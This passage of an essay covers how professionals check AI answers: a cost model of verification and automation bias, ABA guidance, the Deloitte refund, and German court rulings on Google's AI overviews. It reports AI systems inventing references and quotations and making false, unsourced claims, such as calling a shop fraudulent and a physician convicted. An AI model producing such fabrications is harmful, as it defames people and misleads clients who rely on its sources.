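A source is useful in this calculation even if it doesn't make the model more accurate. If the system displays the right row of the manufacturer's table, the check might take two minutes and cost $3 instead of $20. But a misleading citation makes the pharmacist less likely to notice an error.

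### When a better model leads to less checking

Professionals who see fewer errors are likely to check less often, which can cancel the benefit of a better model. If a share *p* of answers contain an error, professionals check a randomly chosen share *s* of the answers, and checking catches a share *d* of the errors, then the share of answers with an uncaught error is *p*(1 − *sd*). The following table assumes that *d* is 90 percent.

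| Model | Error rate | Share of answers checked | Uncaught errors per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 4% | All | 40 |
| Newer | 1% | All | 10 |
| Newer | 1% | Two thirds | 40 |
| Newer | 1% | Half | 55 |

The newer model makes a quarter as many errors, but if people skip a third of their checks, as many errors reach patients as before. At the prices above, skipping those checks would save about $67,000 of pharmacists' time but let through 30 more wrong doses, which would cost $1.5 million. The same reduction in checking would be sensible for package names.

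Experiments on automation bias suggest that people who still check may also do so less carefully, which would lower *d*. The table shows only that better language models could leave total harm in a hospital or a law firm unchanged. No study has yet measured whether they do.

Skipping checks only on answers that a model hasn't flagged as doubtful is safer than skipping them at random. Suppose a model gave 1,000 legal citations, of which 50 were wrong, and flagged 100 as doubtful, including 45 of the wrong ones. The error rate among the other 900 would be about 0.6 percent, below the 1.1 percent at which reading the decision breaks even. A model that reliably flagged doubtful answers could therefore save much of the work of checking. With drug doses, equally good flags would still leave too many errors among the unflagged answers for the pharmacist to stop checking them.

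### What professions expect of their members

The calculation includes harm to everyone. A professional who considered only their own losses would check too little, because most of the harm from a wrong dose falls on the patient. Professional duties correct for this by making the person who uses the advice responsible for it.

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers that how much they must check depends on the AI tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts may not have to read every one, if they have already compared its summaries with a sample of the contracts and found them accurate. The association thus lets lawyers rely on a tool's track record, provided they have established it themselves on the same kind of work. This is more lenient than the rule for court filings, where the Ninth Circuit expects lawyers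 to read every authority they cite. Britain's General Medical Council advises doctors that they are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI.

Clients may expect sources even when they have no complaint about the advice. Voss reports that in October 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee of about AU$440,000 for a government review, after readers found invented academic references and a made-up quotation in it. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. Even if that was true, the government had paid for evidence it could examine as well as for the conclusions.

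### Who answers for a statement that no source makes

If a model makes a claim that no document supports, there may be no author to hold responsible. A regional court in Munich dealt with this problem when it ruled against Google on May 28 in LG München I (2026). In January someone had searched for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI overview, a summary shown with the search results, described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

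The judges rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying information from other websites, and that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. They treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, gave advice, and contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The fact that a reader could have discovered the error did not excuse it, especially as the overview could be understood on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

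The judges also reasoned that if Google were not liable, the publisher might have no effective remedy. It could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the claims.

According to the judges, Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on. The ruling doesn't require Google to find out which training documents led to the error. The judges did not decide whether the duty to compare begins only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form, and Google still had not made the comparison. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the overview is.

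Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). In a statement that Security Management reprinted, the company said that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews were accurate. Citing a track record is a weak defence here. The overviews may well be right nearly all the time, but that doesn't help a publisher that one of them falsely accuses of fraud.

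The ruling is an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop making the statements but awards no damages. It also concerns a company's reputation, so it doesn't settle who would pay if a patient followed a wrong dose. Four days later, another court took a different view of AI overviews. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume seller objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The judges held that a reasonable user understands such a text as a summary of other people's websites, and that the search company neither controls its content nor adopts it as its own.

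The two decisions may be easier to reconcile than they look, because the Berlin case was mainly about trademark law, where the question is whether a company uses a brand name in its own commercial communication. The perfume seller objected to the brand names regardless of their source, while the Munich judges relied heavily on the fact that the claims appeared in no source.

Other German courts have taken positions closer to the Munich court's. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, describes how a court in Aachen issued an injunction after Google's AI Mode falsely stated that a senior physician had been convicted of sexual coercion. The system had apparently combined his name with reports about another former employee of the same hospital, and the newspaper articles it linked to did not name him. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees courts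 in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm converging, though he does not discuss the Berlin decision.

The Hamm ruling, which rests on unfair-competition law, may matter most to professionals. *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a German financial news report, interprets it as making firms such as insurance brokers responsible for what their chatbots tell clients, even if another company developed the model. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.
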